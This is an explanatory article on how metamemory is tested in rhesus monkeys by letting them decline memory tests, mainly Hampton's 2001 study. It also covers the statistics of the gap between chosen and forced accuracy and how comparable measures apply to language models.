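# Chosen and forced memory tests in monkeys, and whether language models can be given an equivalent test

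## What is a monkey being asked when it may decline a memory test?

Metamemory is the ability to monitor one's own memory and act on the result. Most people, as Times Higher Education noted, can tell whether they remember a telephone number correctly before they dial it. Metamemory is part of metacognition, the broader ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Psychologists study metamemory in people mostly by asking them about it. Since the 1990s they have also studied it in animals, especially rhesus monkeys, by letting the animal skip some of its memory tests and recording which ones it skips.

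The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they speak fluently about their own knowledge whether or not their words reflect it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models that gave them. *Don't Ask* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models' hedges and stated confidence are a poor guide to their actual uncertainty. Because of this problem, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrowed the method used with animals. Instead of asking models how sure they were, it let them abstain by handing a question to a teammate.

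A monkey cannot say "I don't remember", and for some researchers that settled the matter. *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys* (Hampton, Engelberg and Brady, 2020) cites two older positions: Endel Tulving and Hans Markowitsch argued in 1994 that other species lack the kind of memory that people can consciously inspect, while Sara Shettleworth argued in 1998 that nobody could find out whether they have it. Conventional memory tests require an answer every time, so an animal that has forgotten has to guess. Experimenters therefore had to add a way for the animal to indicate that it has forgotten.

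### One trial from start to finish

The usual memory task is delayed matching to sample. The subject sees an image (the sample), waits, and must then pick it out from several images. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used this task with two rhesus monkeys and gave them a way to decline the test.

In a trial of his experiment, a monkey studies a picture on a touch-sensitive screen. The picture then disappears for a delay long enough that the monkey sometimes forgets it. After the delay, the screen shows two options, one to accept a memory test and one to decline it, but not yet the test images. If the monkey accepts, the images appear and it must touch the one it saw earlier. It gets a peanut if it chooses correctly and nothing if it chooses wrongly. If it declines, it skips the test and gets an ordinary food pellet, which it likes less than a peanut but is certain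 to receive.

On some trials the screen offers only the option to take the test, so the monkey has to answer however well it remembers. This is a forced test. A chosen test is one the monkey took when it could have declined. A trial on which the monkey declines is neither, and has no score because there is no answer to mark. In a later experiment, reported in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) offered the choice on two-thirds of trials and forced the test on the rest.

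Nobody can explain these rules to a monkey, so it learns them from the rewards, in stages. Hampton first trained his monkeys on plain matching. He then gradually lengthened the delay until they got some tests right and some wrong, and introduced the decline option only after that.

In the trial above, the monkey decides before it sees the test images, so its decision is a prospective judgment. Many other experiments show the test images and the decline option together, which makes the decision a concurrent judgment. Templer and colleagues did this, but their test images did not respond to touch until the monkey had accepted the test. With the images in view, a monkey might decline because they look confusingly alike or because it notices itself hesitating between them, and neither requires it to consult its memory before the test arrives. A monkey making a prospective judgment cannot decline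 for either reason, because it has not yet seen the images.

### Two predictions

If a monkey can tell when it has forgotten, it should be more accurate on chosen tests than on forced tests. Forced tests provide a baseline because the monkey must take them whether its memory is good or poor. If it declines tests when its memory is poor, the tests it chooses to take are the ones it is likely to pass. The chosen-forced gap is accuracy on chosen tests minus accuracy on forced tests. A monkey that declined at random, or whenever it wanted a pellet, would decline equally often whether its memory was good or poor, so it would score about the same on both kinds of test.

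The other prediction is that the monkey should decline most often when its memory has weakened or never formed. Experimenters can create these conditions by lengthening the delay between the sample and the test, or by running no-sample trials, in which the screen shows nothing to remember but the delay and the two options follow as usual. The experimenter can only guess at what the monkey remembers on an ordinary trial, but knows that it has no memory of the answer on a no-sample trial. A monkey that checks its memory should therefore decline the no-sample test and take the pellet.

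Both predictions follow if a monkey's choice depends on a single quantity, the strength of its memory trace when it decides. A monkey that declines whenever trace strength falls below some level will show the chosen-forced gap, and it will also decline more after long delays and most of all when there is no trace. Testing both predictions matters because either result alone has another possible explanation. The gap could appear because the monkey declined when it was tired or distracted, since it would also tend to do badly on those trials. More declining after long delays could come from a monkey having learned that long waits usually end without a peanut. Hampton's two monkeys showed both predicted results, which is a large part of why the 2001 study is considered important evidence.

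### Why the rewards have to be right

A monkey has no reason to reveal how well it remembers unless doing so earns it more reward. Declining the test must therefore earn more on average than taking it when the monkey's memory is poor, and less when its memory is good.

A monkey that accepts a test gets a large reward if it answers correctly and nothing if it answers wrongly, while declining brings a small guaranteed reward. Accepting brings more on average when the large reward multiplied by the chance of being right exceeds the small reward. Templer and colleagues gave two pellets for a correct answer and one for declining, so the break-even point was a one-half chance of being right. A monkey that is 90% likely to be right can expect 1.8 pellets from the test and should take it.

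In that experiment, the monkeys saw five images in sequence and then had to touch whichever of two had come first. A monkey that remembered nothing would guess correctly half the time and get one pellet on average, the same as for declining, so the pellets alone gave it no reason to prefer either option. After an error, the screen also went blank for a while, and this delay probably made declining the better choice. Crystal (2019) describes rewards with the same structure for rats, with six pellets for a correct answer, three for declining and none for an error. In a task with two possible answers, guessing would again earn the same number of pellets on average as declining.

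A monkey that has forgotten has more reason to decline when the test shows more images, because a guess is less likely to be right. In *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019) used a matching test with four images, where a blind guess succeeds one time in four. If the guaranteed reward for declining is worth half the reward for a correct answer, guessing earns on average half as much as declining, and a monkey that has forgotten should clearly decline.

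The break-even point can't be calculated this exactly for peanuts and pellets, because it depends on how much a given monkey prefers peanuts. A monkey that strongly prefers peanuts will take tests on fairly weak memories, while a cautious one will decline at the first doubt, so they will decline at different rates. Both should still decline tests on their weaker memories first, and the two predictions require only that.

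An experimenter can learn about a monkey's memory from its choice to take or decline a test only if declining earns a smaller reward than a correct answer but still earns something. If the two rewards were equal, a monkey with a perfect memory could decline every test without losing any reward. If declining earned nothing, even a monkey that had forgotten everything would do better to guess.

### Why the monkey does not need words

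In 2001 the zoologist Donald Griffin published a commentary, *Animals know more than we used to think*, in the same journal issue as Hampton's study. He noted that even scientists who successfully study animal cognition object strongly to any talk of animal awareness. The standard objection is that animals cannot tell us what they remember. Hampton answers that being able to inspect one's memory changes what one can do, and that the change shows in behavior as well as in speech.

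Hampton and colleagues ask what a creature with access to its own memories can do that a creature without such access cannot. In their example, you are about to greet an acquaintance at a party. You can often tell before you speak whether you will remember the name, and if you won't, you can ask a friend or move away. A conventional memory test offers no such way out. The option to decline provides one, and on this reading accepting the test corresponds to "I remember" and declining it to "I forget". Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, sort the animal experiments by whether the animal can avoid the problem, as it does by declining a test, look for the missing information, or bet on its own success.

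The choice even has one advantage over a spoken report, because a monkey that accepts a test it cannot pass goes without its pellet, while a person who wrongly says "yes, I remember" loses nothing unless somebody checks.

A monkey's choice to take or decline a test cannot show whether remembering feels like anything to the monkey. Templer and colleagues say only that such responses "may be functionally equivalent" to a person's "I do not remember". Subias and colleagues describe the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An animal might be uncertain, and react sensibly to being uncertain, without knowing that it is uncertain. Declining a test doesn't show whether the animal has that knowledge. Metamemory in the sense used here doesn't require self-conscious reflection, only that the state of the memory guides the choice, whatever that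 is like for the monkey.

### Hampton's four requirements

The decline option is one of several designs, and researchers needed a standard that would apply to all of them. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton proposed four requirements that any laboratory demonstration of metacognition must meet. He illustrates them with a student taking an exam, but they apply equally well to the monkey.

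1. There must be a primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency. For the student this is answering questions, and for the monkey it is matching the sample.

2. That behaviour must vary. A monkey that always found the right image would have no bad memories to avoid, and a monkey that always guessed would have no good ones to keep. This is why Hampton lengthened the delay until his monkeys fell somewhere between chance and perfection.

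3. There must be a secondary behaviour, just as observable, from which one can infer that the subject is monitoring or regulating the first. The student skips a question. The monkey declines a test.

4. The experimenter must measure whether the two go together. Were the questions that the student skipped ones she could not have answered? Hampton adds that this check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, and the no-sample trial is the clearest case of such control.

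A test of metacognition needs a behaviour that can be scored, variation in that behaviour, a second behaviour, and a correlation between the two. It doesn't require evidence of consciousness or language, so an animal can pass, and by 2009 several species had. The first report of metacognition in an animal came from a bottlenosed dolphin, which J. David Smith and colleagues tested in 1995. The dolphin had to choose one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. It made more mistakes as the lower tones got closer to 2,100 hertz. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one, and it used this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz.

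The dolphin may nonetheless have simply learned to choose the third paddle when it heard tones in a range that had earned it few rewards, much as it had learned to use the other two. The pitch of the tone is a public cue, meaning information about difficulty that an onlooker could use as well as the subject. The length of the delay in a memory test is another. Hampton illustrates the point with two questions a friend might ask a psychologist. If the friend asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to check her own memory, which nobody else can do for her. If the friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes without consulting any particular memory, and the friend could have predicted her answer about as well as she could.

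Hampton's definition is deliberately broad, and an animal that relies on public cues satisfies it. A monkey that declines a test because the wait was long has monitored the wait, not its memory, so the definition is too broad for metamemory. Meeting the four requirements is therefore necessary but far from sufficient to show metamemory. Hampton concedes that, because animals cannot describe what they were doing, the only way to show metamemory in them is to rule out the likely public cues one at a time.

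## What did the 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys do and find?

Hampton's experiment followed a plan that Sara Shettleworth and Alastair Inman had already tried on pigeons. Shettleworth had argued in 1998 that nobody could find out whether animals can inspect their memories. She then published an attempt to find out, *Detecting metamemory in nonverbal subjects* (1999), with Inman, who was a postdoctoral fellow in her laboratory at the University of Toronto.

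### The pigeons that came first

Inman and Shettleworth gave pigeons a delayed matching-to-sample task and sometimes let them skip the test for a smaller, guaranteed reward. They compared the birds' accuracy on chosen and forced tests, as Hampton later did with monkeys. In their first experiment, the decline option appeared together with the test images. When the pigeons had to decide before seeing the test, they were no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones.

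The order matters because of what Hampton, in 2009, called response competition. An animal can make only one response at a time. A pigeon that remembers the sample is strongly inclined to peck the matching image, and usually does so quickly. A pigeon that has forgotten isn't strongly inclined to peck any of the images, so it is slower to choose one and more likely to peck a decline option if one is shown beside them. It therefore mostly declines tests it would have failed, and scores better on chosen tests than on forced ones without ever checking its memory. Hampton compares this to a rat in a maze that knows where the food is and explores little elsewhere because it can't do that while going straight to the food.

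If the animal has to decide before the test appears, the test images cannot compete with the decline option. Any remaining gap between chosen and forced tests must have another cause. The pigeons' gap disappeared with this change, which suggests that they could not tell whether they remembered.

Iwasaki (2019) thinks it may be too early to conclude that. Pigeons have shown signs of monitoring what they perceive, as opposed to what they remember, in experiments where they had to tell stimuli apart. Iwasaki suspects that the matching task is a poor test of their metamemory because the sample changes on every trial, and keeping the current one in working memory, the short-term store for information in use, may be too demanding for a pigeon. But Jennifer Sutton and Shettleworth returned to the question in 2008 and also found little evidence of metamemory in pigeons.

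The pigeons' failure to show the chosen-forced gap gives the monkey results more weight. Pigeons learn readily from rewards, so if ordinary reward learning were enough to produce the gap, we would expect them to show it too, unless the matching task is too hard for them. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, does not think this settles anything. An animal that fails one task may still have the ability, and a new method may reveal it. A difference between species also doesn't show how the successful species does the task.

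### How Hampton set up the comparison

Hampton tested two male rhesus monkeys. The choice came before the test images, which was the order in which the pigeons had failed. On two-thirds of trials a monkey could take or decline the test, and on the rest it had to take it.

The forced trials differed from the others only in lacking the symbol for declining the test, so the monkey had the same time to forget the image in both. It also had the same reason to study the image, because it couldn't tell which kind of trial it was in until the symbols appeared. If Hampton had run the forced tests in a separate block, a difference in accuracy might have arisen because the monkey performed poorly that day, or because it had stopped studying images it expected to be able to skip.

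Hampton also used new images, with which the monkeys had no reward history, instead of one small, familiar set. Some pictures are harder to remember or easier to confuse than others. A monkey that saw the same pictures for months could learn that tests on a striped one, for example, usually end without a peanut. It could then decline the test whenever it saw stripes, and it would score higher on chosen tests than on forced tests because it had avoided the difficult picture. Its choice would rest on its reward history with the picture, which an experimenter could also have used to predict the result.

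New images do not remove every cue of this kind. A monkey could learn a general rule, such as that plain pictures are harder to remember than vivid ones, and apply it to a picture it had never seen. According to Hampton's later account of these cues, if an animal's performance carries over immediately to new stimuli, one can conclude that it was not relying on the particular stimuli that changed. This leaves open whether it was relying on its memory.

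### Chosen tests against forced tests

Hampton first compared the monkeys' accuracy on chosen and forced tests. Both monkeys were more accurate on the chosen tests, so they were declining tests they would have been less likely to pass.

This result is hard to explain by cues that were the same on every trial. If the wait is always the same length, a monkey can't use it to tell which images it has forgotten. It also can't use the test images, or any hesitation over them, because it decides whether to take the test before they appear.

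That leaves events that differ from trial to trial and happen to accompany forgetting. Hampton lists noises in the test environment, itches, and bouts of grooming. If a door bangs while the image is on the screen, the monkey might look round, miss most of the image and later do badly. After enough such trials, it could learn to decline the test whenever a door has banged. It would then score higher on chosen tests than on forced tests by using the bang as its cue, much as the dolphin may have used the pitch of the tone. A monkey that stops to scratch could likewise learn to decline after scratching. An experimenter can't watch for every event of this kind, and some, such as itches, can't be seen.

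### Trials with nothing to remember

Hampton dealt with these events by means of no-sample trials, which removed the memory without adding the distraction.

On some trials the monkeys saw no sample, so they had nothing to remember. A monkey that used distractions such as banging doors or itches to decide when to decline the test should decline about as often on these trials as on others, because the distractions are no more common. A monkey that relied on its memory should decline much more often. The monkeys did decline more often when there had been no sample, as expected if they relied on memory.

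This probe let Hampton claim to have excluded a wide variety of environmental and behavioural cues without ruling out each one individually. Any event that merely tends to accompany forgetting, including events Hampton never thought of, should be no more frequent on a trial where no forgetting occurred.

But the probe has its own weakness, because the monkey can see that the image is missing. Someone watching the screen could advise the monkey to decline the test without knowing anything about its memory. A monkey that had taken many no-sample tests could learn to take the pellet whenever no picture appeared. The probe is therefore most informative when the situation is new to the animal, before it can learn such a rule. Crystal, who doubts that the experiment demonstrates metacognition, still treats both the missing sample and the changed delays in Hampton's study as tests in which the monkeys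 met something new.

The novelty of the no-sample trials answers the worry about learning but raises a smaller one, that a monkey may choose the guaranteed pellet because the trial is strange. The no-sample result alone can't distinguish this from a monkey recognizing that it has no memory of a picture. The first experiment helps because all its trials were ordinary, and the monkeys still declined the tests they were more likely to fail. Unease about odd trials can't explain that, and banging doors can't explain why the monkeys declined more often on no-sample trials. Someone who rejects the memory account needs a different explanation for each result, or one that covers both.

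### Shorter and longer waits

The no-sample trial had given the monkeys nothing to remember. In the last experiment, Hampton weakened their memories gradually by varying the delay.

According to Griffin, the monkeys mostly took the test after waiting 15 to 30 seconds. After two to four minutes, one of them always declined, and the other was much more likely to decline than after a short wait.

Taken alone, this result is the weakest of the three as evidence of metamemory. The length of the wait is a public cue, and the monkeys could have learned during training that longer waits brought fewer peanuts. They couldn't decline tests at that stage, but an animal that had learned to expect little after a long wait might well decline the test and take the pellet once it had that option.

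Comparing chosen and forced tests after the same delay gives stronger evidence. A monkey might decline tests based only on the length of the delay, for example by taking 80% of tests after a short delay and 20% after a long one. The tests it took at any one delay would then be a random sample of all the tests at that delay, so it should do as well on them as on forced tests. If it does better on chosen tests at a given delay, it must be using something besides the delay to decide which tests to take.

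Crystal describes one monkey that declined more tests as the delay grew and was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced tests, particularly after long delays. A monkey that checks its memory should produce this pattern. Nearly all its memories are good after a short delay, so it gains little by choosing. After a long delay, some memories are good and others bad, and a monkey that can tell them apart gains a good deal by taking the test only when its memory is good. If a monkey declines every test at some long delay, the comparison can't be made there because there are no chosen tests to score.

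### The criterion that one monkey missed

Hampton reports that one monkey unequivocally met his criteria under all conditions and that the other met them in all but one case. Griffin reports that both monkeys declined more often after long waits, so the second monkey probably met that criterion. Crystal illustrates the experiment with a monkey that both declined more often after long waits and showed the gap growing with difficulty. Most likely, the other monkey did not clearly show the gap when the delays varied. This is an inference from Crystal's choice of example, and a reviewer might also choose one animal's graph because it is tidier.

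If the inference is right, the second monkey fell short in the more informative half of the experiment. A monkey that declines tests after long waits, but is no more accurate on the tests it chooses than on forced ones, could be responding only to how much time has passed. The evidence that the second monkey could judge its own memory would then have to come from the other two experiments, in which it behaved as Hampton predicted.

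Shea and Heyes, in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, write only that the study suggests metamemory in "at least one" macaque. One clear case is enough to show that rhesus monkeys can do this, provided that the case is sound, but showing that they generally do takes more animals than Hampton had. Later experiments added some, and Subias and colleagues report that those monkeys also tended to decline the test after longer waits or when there had been no sample.

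### What Hampton concluded

The conclusion that Hampton defends is more modest than the title of his paper. He argues that once the probes have excluded the other cues, the most likely explanation is that the monkeys detected the absence of memory. This says nothing about how they detect it. In 2009 Hampton sketched three ways in which an animal might do so:

- It might have something like a flag that indicates whether a memory is present, without any access to what the memory contains.
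- It might call up the image and judge how vivid it is.
- It might try to recall the episode of studying the image, and decline when it can't.

These three differ greatly in sophistication. The monkey with the flag knows only that there is something to find, like a person who sees the message light on but hasn't played the message. The monkey that recalls the episode has something close to what people mean by remembering an event. Hampton's experiment can't distinguish the three, because each would lead the monkey to decline the test after a long wait or when it was shown no image.

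Hampton's conclusion does not require a special kind of learning. The monkeys learned from peanut and pellet rewards when to decline the test, as they might have learned to decline it whenever a red light came on. Hampton sees no reason to think that a private signal controls behaviour by different rules from a light. He claims that in this experiment the signal was the state of the monkey's own memory, so the monkey was better placed than an onlooker to know when to decline.

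This matters to Hampton because psychologists distinguish two kinds of human memory. People can bring some memories to mind and describe them. Other memories affect what people do without becoming conscious. For example, someone can ride a bicycle without being able to say how, or recognise a word faster because they saw it a few minutes ago, without recalling it. The distinction is central to theories of human memory, but researchers had found it hard to show anything like it in animals, which left open the possibility that only people have the conscious kind. A monkey that can act on whether it remembers has one of the abilities that go with conscious memory in people. Hampton calls this a functional parallel, meaning that the monkey's memory serves some of the same functions.

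Hampton did not claim that the monkeys' memories are conscious, and thought it probably impossible to document the subjective side of memory in an animal that cannot speak. The psychologist Marc Hauser praised the study to Times Higher Education but was similarly cautious about what the monkeys experience. The more modest conclusion, that the monkeys can monitor their own memory, is still disputed. Crystal grants that Hampton's design came to be seen as the gold standard in the field, partly because Hampton considered simple alternative explanations so carefully. But he argues that a model without self-monitoring can also predict the results of the changed delays and the missing sample.

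## What does the gap between chosen and forced accuracy measure?

Both sides of the dispute over Hampton's monkeys accept that the animals did better on chosen tests than on forced ones, but they disagree about why. Crystal calls this gap "accuracy divergence", and a short formula shows what its size depends on.

### The formula

Suppose a subject accepts a share a of the tests that it could decline. Let C be its accuracy on these chosen tests, and let D be the accuracy it would have had on the tests it declined. Forced tests are a mixture of tests the subject would have accepted and tests it would have declined, in the same proportions. Its accuracy on forced tests, F, is therefore a weighted average:

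F = a × C + (1 − a) × D

Subtracting both sides from C gives the gap:

C − F = (1 − a) × (C − D)

The gap between chosen and forced accuracy equals the share of tests the subject declines, multiplied by the difference between its accuracy on the tests it accepts (C) and the accuracy it would have had on the tests it declines (D). Only C − D reflects how well the subject tells its strong memories from its weak ones. The share it declines also depends on how much it likes the guaranteed reward.

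Suppose a monkey accepts 60% of tests, gets 85% of those right, and gets 69% right when forced. The tests it would have accepted contribute 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51 to its forced accuracy. The other 0.18 must come from the 40% it would have declined, so its accuracy on those tests is D = 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45. The gap is 0.85 − 0.69 = 0.16, which equals the share of tests declined (0.40) times the difference in accuracy between accepted and declined tests (0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40). If each test shows four images, guessing is right 25% of the time, so this monkey would have beaten guessing on the tests it declined, which means it was declining tests when its memory was weak as well as when it had none.

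The formula assumes that forced trials are like the other trials except that the monkey cannot decline. Hampton's design does much to ensure this, but a monkey might still react to the missing option. Suppose a monkey declines at random and would get 70% right on any test it answered carefully, but it gets careless when it can't decline for a pellet and scores 65% on forced tests. It would show a gap of 0.05 without monitoring its memory.

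The value of D gives a rough check on this. If the monkey in the example had scored 55% on forced tests instead of 69%, D would be (0.55 − 0.51) / 0.40 = 0.10. A monkey that is trying could hardly score that far below chance, so either the forced tests were disturbing it or there were too few trials to trust the figures.

### The answers nobody sees

Researchers can only infer D for a monkey, because the monkey never takes the tests it declines. They can't give it a declined test later, since its memory will have faded further, and showing it the picture again would give it another chance to study. They could sometimes give a monkey the test right after it declines, but the monkey would soon learn that declining doesn't work.

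With a language model, researchers can observe D. They can ask it the same question twice, once with the option to abstain and once without, each time in a new conversation that contains nothing from the other. They then score only its forced answers to the questions on which it abstained. The result is still an estimate of what the model would have answered, for two reasons. Models usually generate their words partly at random, so the second answer may differ from the one the model would have given the first time. An instruction that mentions abstaining may also change the model's answers when it doesn't abstain.

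Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, observed these answers differently. He had 20 language models answer every question, then asked them whether to keep or withdraw each answer. This gives a score for every withdrawn answer, but the model decides with its own answer in view, whereas Hampton's monkeys made a prospective judgment, before taking the test.

### When a subject should decline

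To earn as much reward as possible, a subject should accept a test when its chance of being right is above the break-even point r / R, where R is the reward for a correct answer and r is the reward for declining. For the rats that earned 6 pellets for a correct answer and 3 for declining, the break-even point is 0.5.

On a test with two possible answers, a subject that picks whichever answer seems likelier is right at least half the time, so its chance of being right never falls below the threshold for declining. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, point out that a subject maximizing its pellets should therefore never decline under the rats' rewards. The rats did decline, which Jozefowiez and colleagues attribute to risk aversion, since many animals prefer a fixed amount of food to a gamble with the same average.

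They model this by raising the number of pellets to a power below 1, so each extra pellet adds less value than the last. The power that best fitted the rats' choices was 0.46, which makes six pellets worth only about 1.4 times as much as three and raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.73. The researchers chose the power to match how often the rats declined, so it isn't independent evidence that the rats were risk-averse. But it does show how much ordinary risk aversion can change the point at which an animal starts declining, and therefore the gap between chosen and forced accuracy.

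### One memory, five different gaps

The table describes a hypothetical monkey taking a four-image test for the same rewards. Its memories fall into five equally common grades, with a 95%, 85%, 75%, 55% or 35% chance of being right, and it can tell the grades apart perfectly. Its forced accuracy is always the average of the five, 0.69. Only the number of grades it is willing to be tested on varies.

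| Grades the monkey accepts | Share accepted (a) | Chosen accuracy (C) | Gap (C − F) | Average pellets when it can decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 4.14 |
| Best four | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.085 | 4.32 |
| Best three | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 4.26 |
| Best two | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 3.96 |
| Best one | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 3.54 |

The monkey that never declines monitors its memory exactly as well as the others but doesn't act on it, so 1 − a is zero and its gap is zero too. A gap of zero is therefore weak evidence against metamemory in a subject that hardly ever declines. Five of the 20 models that Cacioli tested kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. We can't tell from their choices whether they lacked information about their errors or had it and didn't use it.

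Among the monkeys that decline, the gap triples from 0.085 to 0.26 while memory and monitoring stay the same. The monkey that maximizes its pellets accepts four grades, because the fourth, at 0.55, is above its threshold of 0.5. A monkey as risk-averse as the rats in the model would have a threshold of 0.73, so it would accept only three grades, and its gap would be nearly twice as large. The monkey with the largest gap earns fewer pellets than the one that never declines. A bigger gap therefore indicates better monitoring, or better use of it, only if the subjects being compared decline about equally often.

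Dividing the gap by the share declined doesn't solve the problem, because the result, C − D, falls from 0.425 to 0.325 in this example as the monkey becomes choosier.

### Easy tests and short experiments

The gap also shrinks when the test is easy. Accuracy on chosen tests cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − F. A monkey that gets 96% of forced tests right can show a gap of at most 0.04, even if it declines exactly the tests it would have failed. A monkey that gets 69% right could reach 0.31 by doing the same. The same small gap may therefore reflect much better monitoring in a subject with high forced accuracy than in one that often fails.

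The gap between C and D also disappears at the other extreme, when a subject guesses on every test. Its correct answers are then lucky, and Fleming and Lau (2014) observe in *How to measure metacognition* that nobody could tell lucky answers from errors by introspection.

Chance also affects the measured gap. Experimenters usually force only a minority of tests, and much of the uncertainty comes from the forced score. Suppose a monkey like the one that accepts 60% gets 300 trials in Hampton's proportions, with 100 forced tests and 200 that it may decline, of which it takes 120. Its true gap is 0.16, but the measured gap would fall between about 0.05 and 0.27 in 95% of such experiments. With 90 trials, 30 of them forced, the range would be about −0.04 to 0.36, so an experimenter could find no gap at all.

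The estimate of D is even less certain, because dividing by 0.4, the share of tests declined, multiplies any error in the forced score by 2.5. In the 300-trial experiment, the estimate could fall between about 0.20 and 0.70. A language model could be asked the same 300 questions twice, once with the option to abstain and once without. If it abstained on 40% of them, this would give 120 forced answers to questions on which it abstained, and the range would narrow to about 0.36 to 0.54.

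### Measures that separate monitoring from willingness

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask people for confidence ratings, because some people are confident about everything and others are too modest to claim certainty even when they are right. Fleming and Lau distinguish *metacognitive sensitivity* (how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their errors) from *metacognitive bias* (how confident they tend to be overall). A monkey's willingness to take tests corresponds to bias, and the gap between chosen and forced accuracy depends on both bias and sensitivity.

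The simplest alternative is the correlation between declining and error. Researchers code each trial as 1 if the subject declined and 0 if it accepted, and again as 1 if its answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The ordinary correlation between these two codes is called phi. *The future of metacognition research* notes that correlations of this kind can be used with any task. But calculating phi requires knowing whether the subject was right on every trial, including the ones it declined. For a monkey, that information has to come from the inferred D, while for a language model researchers can get it by asking again.

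The imaginary monkey's phi is 0.37 when the monkey accepts four grades, 0.42 at three, 0.37 at two and 0.28 at one. Phi varies less than the gap, but it still changes when only the monkey's willingness to take the test changes, and it is undefined for a monkey that never declines. Cacioli uses a related measure, the withdraw delta, which is the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. This too is close to zero for a model that keeps nearly everything, and it can't be calculated if the model makes no errors. For example, DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on five tasks, although it had answered everything correctly on four of them.

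AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) goes further because it does not depend on any one cut-off between accepting and declining. It is the probability that the subject was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen error, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that the subject's confidence carries no information about its accuracy, and 1 means that it was more confident in every correct answer than in any error. The imaginary monkey's AUROC is 0.78 in every row of the table because the calculation uses all five grades of memory, not the point at which the monkey starts declining.

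Drawing the whole curve requires a graded signal on every trial and a score for every answer. A person can give a rating from 1 to 4, and a language model can give a stated confidence or the probability it assigned to its answer. A monkey that only accepts or declines gives just one cut-off, which isn't enough. An experimenter could get more cut-offs by changing the reward for declining from session to session, or by having the monkey answer every test and then bet on its answer.

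AUROC rises when the task gets easier. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large datasets from people making simple visual judgments. AUROC, phi and the other measures that don't adjust for difficulty all rose substantially on the easier trials. So if one subject has an AUROC of 0.80 and another 0.70, the first may simply have had an easier test.

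Meta-d′ was designed to correct for this. It comes from signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made on noisy evidence. The theory's d′ measures how well a subject tells two kinds of stimulus apart. It is the distance between the average internal signals the two kinds produce, in units of the signals' spread. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct in a two-choice test. An ideal subject's confidence would make full use of the same evidence as its answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ this ideal subject would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the real subject's confidence does.

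Researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′ because the two are in the same units. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means that it reflects 70% of that evidence.

Meta-d′ rises as the task gets easier. Rahnev found that dividing it by d′ removes most of this effect. The difference between the hardest and easiest trials shrank from about 2.5 standard deviations to about 0.2 and reversed direction. He found no perfect measure but considers the ratio a good default.

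Calculating the ratio takes a lot of data. The task must normally offer two choices, which excludes matching tests with four images, and every answer needs both a confidence level and a score. Rahnev advises at least 100 trials per person, and 400 for comparing individuals. He also recommends tests easy enough to keep d′ above 1, because dividing by a number near zero makes the ratio unstable. Few animal experiments meet these requirements. Fleming and Lau counted Hampton's monkeys among the animals with metacognitive sensitivity, but wrote that nobody knew whether macaques matched people in efficiency.

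Language models can supply enough trials for this method, but open questions don't fit it well. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports 224,000 answers from four small open models, using the probability each model gave its own answer as its confidence. The models' ranking by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was the reverse of their ranking by AUROC, with Mistral highest on AUROC and lowest on the ratio. But open questions have no two stimuli to tell apart, so the study treated each model's correct answers and its errors as the two stimuli. Its d′ therefore already measures how well confidence separates right from wrong. Although dividing by d′ removes the effect of how much a person knows in a two-choice test, it doesn't do the same for the models here, so the reversed ranking is hard to interpret.

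All of these measures, including the gap, also depend on keeping difficulty constant. The monkey that goes only by the delay accepts 80% of tests after a short delay and 20% after a long one. If the two delays are equally common and it gets 90% right after the short one and 50% after the long one, its accuracy is 82% on chosen tests and 70% on forced tests. The gap is 0.12 and its choices give an AUROC of 0.64, though within a single delay the gap would be 0 and the AUROC 0.5. The monkey is using a public cue, and no formula applied to the pooled trials can distinguish that from monitoring its memory.

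## Has the result held up in later studies?

Hampton's evidence came from two monkeys, and one of them missed one of his criteria. Some support for the finding already existed. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Templer, 2009) describes an experiment that J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1998, three years before Hampton's. Their monkeys saw a list of images and then judged whether another image had been on it. The monkeys declined most often when the image came from the middle of the list, which monkeys usually remember worst. They were also more accurate when they could decline than when they couldn't.

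Most later comparisons of chosen and forced tests in monkeys come from Hampton's own laboratory at Emory University. They vary what the monkey has to remember, how much practice it has had at declining tests, and whether it decides before or after it sees the test.

### Raisins under cups

Templer's thesis, which Hampton supervised, replaced the touch-sensitive screen with a tray of four identical cups. While the monkey watched, an experimenter put two raisins under one cup. A barrier then hid the tray for 6, 12 or 48 seconds, depending on how well that monkey remembered, before the tray slid within reach. The monkey could lift one cup and keep whatever it found. On two-thirds of trials it could instead slide aside a small green panel, which always covered one raisin. The experimenter wore a darkened face shield so that the monkeys couldn't follow a glance to the right cup.

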